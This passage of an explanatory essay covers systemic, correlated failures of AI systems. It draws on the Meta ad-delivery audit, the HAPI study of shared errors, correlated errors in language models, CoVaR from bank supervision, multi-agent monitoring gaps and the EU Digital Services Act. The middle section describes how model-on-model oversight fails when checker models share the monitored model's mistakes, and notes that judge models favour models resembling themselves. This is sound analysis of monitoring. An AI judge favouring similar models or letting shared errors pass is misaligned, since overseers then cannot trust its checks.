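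Meta has voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit, but the audit suggests that it has much less effect there. Black users received 60% to 65% of the hair advert's impressions with the system off, 43% to 44% with a housing label, and 55% to 60% with a job or credit label. An outsider could discover this for a few hundred dollars, but the official reviewer had no mandate to check it.

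The settlement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. The department's case summary lists five reports from the reviewer, the last of which Guidehouse updated in December 2024. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of *disparate impact*, in which a practice harms one group more than another without anyone intending it. That makes a similar federal case less likely, since systemic harms are usually unintended.

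### People whom every system gets wrong

An audit of one company can't show what happens to people who deal with several. Suppose three employers consider the same ten good candidates, and each wrongly rejects two. If they all reject the same two, those two get no offers. If each rejects a different two, everybody gets at least two offers. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so checking the employers separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

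In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern in commercial AI. They used HAPI, a three-year record of how nine systems from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft performed on 11 standard datasets. HAPI covers 1.7 million data points, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023). Three competing systems performed each of three tasks: recognising spoken commands, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and naming the emotion on a face.

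The researchers called a case a *systemic failure* when all three systems got it wrong. Some of these failures happen by chance, so the researchers compared the actual number with the number expected if the systems made their mistakes independently. If mistakes are independent, the chance that all three systems are wrong is the product of their error rates. For three systems that are each wrong 10% of the time, that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

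The actual rate was higher than this on all 11 datasets. Here are four of them, with the independent rate worked out from the published error rates:

| Dataset | Error rates | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Reviews (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
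| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

In the last row, the best system was wrong less than 2% of the time, so it would look good in any ordinary test. But out of 30,000 recordings, all the systems failed on about 300, compared with about one if their failures had been independent.

Improving individual systems did little to reduce systemic failures. Amazon's program for judging reviews became 2.5 percentage points more accurate on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021. It corrected 78 errors that both of its rivals had also made, but it made 78 new errors on reviews that both rivals had already got wrong, so the number of systemic failures stayed the same. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, cases that the other systems had failed made up 27% of the possible gain but only about 10% of the actual gain.

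Some of the excess must come from difficult cases. Suppose a fifth of recordings are noisy, and each of the three systems gets 40% of those wrong but only 2.5% of the rest. Each system's overall error rate is still 10%, but even if the systems have nothing in common, all three fail on 0.2 × 0.4³, or about 1.3%, of recordings. That is 13 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

The researchers tested this explanation and found that it accounts for only part of the pattern. It would match the data only if about a quarter of all cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average. Systems also failed together on some faces whose expressions nearly all human judges agreed on. Shared training data or components might explain the rest, but the companies publish too little about their systems for anyone to check.

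The cases in HAPI are recordings, reviews and photographs, and the dataset doesn't follow people over time. Someone whose voice all three systems misheard once might have no trouble the next day. The overlap in mistakes therefore doesn't measure how many people cannot use any voice assistant.

People's mistakes overlap too. In a set of 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' mistakes overlapped even more than those of two AI models. On the darkest skin, the two models were wrong about the same photograph 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. But the dermatologists' overlap didn't vary significantly with skin tone. A patient with dark skin would therefore gain less from a second model's opinion than a patient with light skin would.

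No company could have found any of this in its own records. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the study, told Stanford HAI that the companies might not know they were all failing the same people.

### Shared mistakes in language models

HAPI ends in 2022, before chatbots became popular, but later work has found similar overlap among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Buying from several suppliers may therefore protect a customer less than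 it appears to.

Shared mistakes between models matter for monitoring because companies increasingly use one model to check another. Suppose a model gets 5% of answers wrong. If a second model checks the answers and independently misses 5% of the errors, 0.25% of answers are wrong and get through. If the checker instead shares half of the first model's mistakes, at least 2.5% get through, ten times as many. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable.

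Different models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Doshi and Hauser's experiment left open whether writers who used different companies' models would produce more varied stories. This result suggests that the gain in variety would be small, though a one-line metaphor is a much narrower task than a story.

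Models can also come to agree by influencing each other. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which agents unsure of a choice changed it to match peers that seemed confident. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this influence, as was also the case in Ashery and colleagues' naming game.

### How bank supervisors measure shared risk

Bank supervisors have faced the same problem for longer. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explains that the term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of a whole market or financial system. Before the 2008 crisis, supervisors mostly checked that each bank held enough capital to cover its own losses. But when prices fall, a careful bank sells assets to protect itself. If many banks own the same assets, their sales push prices down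 further and force others to sell, so banks can fail together even when each follows sensible rules.

The usual measure of a single bank's risk is *value at risk* (VaR). A bank's 95% weekly VaR is the loss that it will stay within in 95 weeks out of 100. If X is the bank's loss and q is the chosen percentage, then

P(X ≤ VaR) = q

In September 2008, during the crisis, the economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed *CoVaR*, which is the value at risk of the whole financial system when one particular bank is in a given state. If S is the system's loss, then

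P(S ≤ CoVaR | the state of the bank) = q

They measured the bank's contribution to systemic risk by comparing a bad week for the bank with a typical one:

ΔCoVaR = CoVaR (when X equals the bank's VaR) − CoVaR (when X equals its median)

Suppose two banks have the same VaR, so a supervisor who looked at them separately would consider them equally risky. The system's weekly loss has a standard deviation of 2% and a correlation of 0.5 with the first bank's loss and 0.1 with the second's. If losses follow a normal distribution, the system's 95% VaR is 2.8% when the first bank has a typical week and 4.5% when it has a bad one. The difference, the first bank's ΔCoVaR, is about 1.6 percentage points. The second bank's is only 0.3. Adrian and Brunnermeier found that real banks' VaR was also a poor guide to their ΔCoVaR.

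CoVaR is criticised mainly for measuring association rather than causation, a limitation its inventors acknowledge. If a property crash hits all banks at once, a bank can have a high ΔCoVaR even if its own failure would hurt nobody else. A supervisor who made that bank hold more capital might not be addressing the cause of the risk.

One can do a similar calculation for AI systems. If the errors of three systems on the spoken digits in HAPI were independent, the second and third would both be wrong 12% of the time, whether or not the first was wrong. But when the first was wrong, the other two were both wrong 59% of the time. The same criticism applies, since a noisy recording could have caused all three errors.

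Banking supervisors can order banks to report what they own and whom they owe, and the official list of the world's most systemically important banks relies on such figures, including size and links with other banks. No supervisor collects the equivalent data for AI, which would include who uses which model and for which decisions.

### Agents that belong to different organisations

Companies are beginning to let AI agents trade and negotiate with other companies' agents, so harms may arise between organisations that have no other connection. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a *population-scale monitoring gap*, in which an organisation can see everything its own agents do but not the wider pattern they are part of.

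Suppose 50 companies each have an agent that orders supplies. A rumour of a shortage appears online, and every agent orders 10% more than usual as a precaution. If each company's weekly orders normally vary by about 10%, nobody will notice anything odd, but the extra orders exhaust the supplier's stock and create the shortage. The rise would be easy to notice for somebody tracking the average of all 50 companies. If their orders usually vary independently, that average normally varies by only 10%/√50, or 1.4%, so a 10% rise is about seven times the normal variation.

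Reid and colleagues propose two remedies for groups of organisations that have agreed on common rules, such as the members of an online marketplace. The first is to require every member to report incidents to the others. A failure that begins in one company's agents may only become visible in another's, and without a report each company has to discover the problem separately. The second is to build shared tools that combine all members' data and look for patterns across the whole population of agents.

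The first remedy, like all incident reporting, works only if somebody notices an incident, and in the example no company had one to report until the shelves were empty. The second remedy would have worked, but companies may be reluctant to show their rivals what they are ordering. They could copy the design of the FDA's Sentinel, in which each organisation keeps its own records and sends back only totals. They would also have to choose carefully which totals to share, because rivals who can see each other's prices find it easier to keep them high.

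The open internet has no marketplace owner to run such tools and nobody with the authority to demand reports. Reid and colleagues say that the methods that might work there are at an early stage and that the institutions to run them do not exist. Even counting the agents is difficult. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners, so it would be a serious mistake to treat a million similar posts as independent agreement.

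There isn't yet much evidence of how serious these harms are. Reid and colleagues describe several of them as theoretical, and Lee and colleagues argue that no existing group of agents has all the features of a real society, such as separate goals, common rules and sustained, large-scale interaction. But this evidence is easier to gather early, while a marketplace can still record a baseline before the agents change it.

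### The EU's Digital Services Act

Toups and colleagues note that no single decision-maker is responsible for systemic failures, so none has much reason to look for them. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes the strongest legal duty to look for harms of this broad kind. Since August 2023, it has required online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their *systemic risks* every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

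The risks include harm to public health, elections, fundamental rights, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. They can come from a service's design, its normal operation or the way people use it. A company therefore can't defend itself by showing that everything worked as intended. Incident-reporting laws mostly apply after an event, but the duty to assess these risks applies even if nothing has happened yet. Companies must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on these risks.

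In 2024, TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain, which gave users points for watching videos that they could exchange for rewards such as vouchers. The European Commission opened a case because TikTok had not first assessed, as EU rules required, whether the rewards would be addictive, particularly for children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and that August it made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU. The Commission did not have to prove that anybody had been harmed, which would have taken much longer.

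In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that features of TikTok's main app, such as endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations, broke the law. It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use in its own data, including how long children spent on the app at night. Time spent on the app at night is close to the kind of measurement that could reveal lost sleep.

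Two other parts of the Act let outsiders check what companies say. Each company must pay for a yearly independent audit and give researchers access to data.

The audits resemble Guidehouse's work for Meta because the company both chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor can establish that a company carried out an assessment and followed its own procedures. Judging the quality of the assessment is harder, since the law sets no thresholds like the 10% in the American settlement. A threshold can leave gaps, as Meta's did, but it gives outsiders something definite to test.

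The companies published their first assessments and audits in late 2024. In 2025 a coalition of civil society groups that had studied these documents complained that they concentrated on harmful content posted by users and included too little about harm from the services' design. The groups also found few measurements that would show whether the companies' safeguards worked. When a company lists its safety features without figures, it describes only its components, and readers can't tell what happened to users.

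The rules that let researchers request internal data took effect only on 29 October 2025, more than two years after the first companies came under the Act. A national regulator has to approve each project, and for most of the big platforms this is the Irish regulator, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Researchers can ask for records of what people saw and for the results of companies' own A/B tests. Unlike the groups in Anthropic's pilot, they would not have to wait for a company to invite them. But a company can object that a request would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

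Researchers also have a right to data that is already public, and companies have resisted even that. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made such data too hard to obtain. In December it fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers, using a misleading verification badge and keeping an inadequate public record of adverts. An outsider would need a good public record of adverts to repeat Ali and colleagues' work on X.

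The Act deals with companies mainly one at a time, so it could miss a harm they cause together. If four apps each reduce teenagers' sleep by three minutes a night, each company might honestly report a negligible effect, even though the teenagers lose 12 minutes in total. The Commission and national regulators must publish a yearly report on the most prominent risks across all the platforms, but that report relies heavily on the separate assessments. The Act was also written for platforms and search engines, so these duties cover a chatbot only if it counts as one.

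Researchers could look for the combined effect by asking all four companies for records of night-time use and linking them, with permission, to data from volunteers' sleep trackers.
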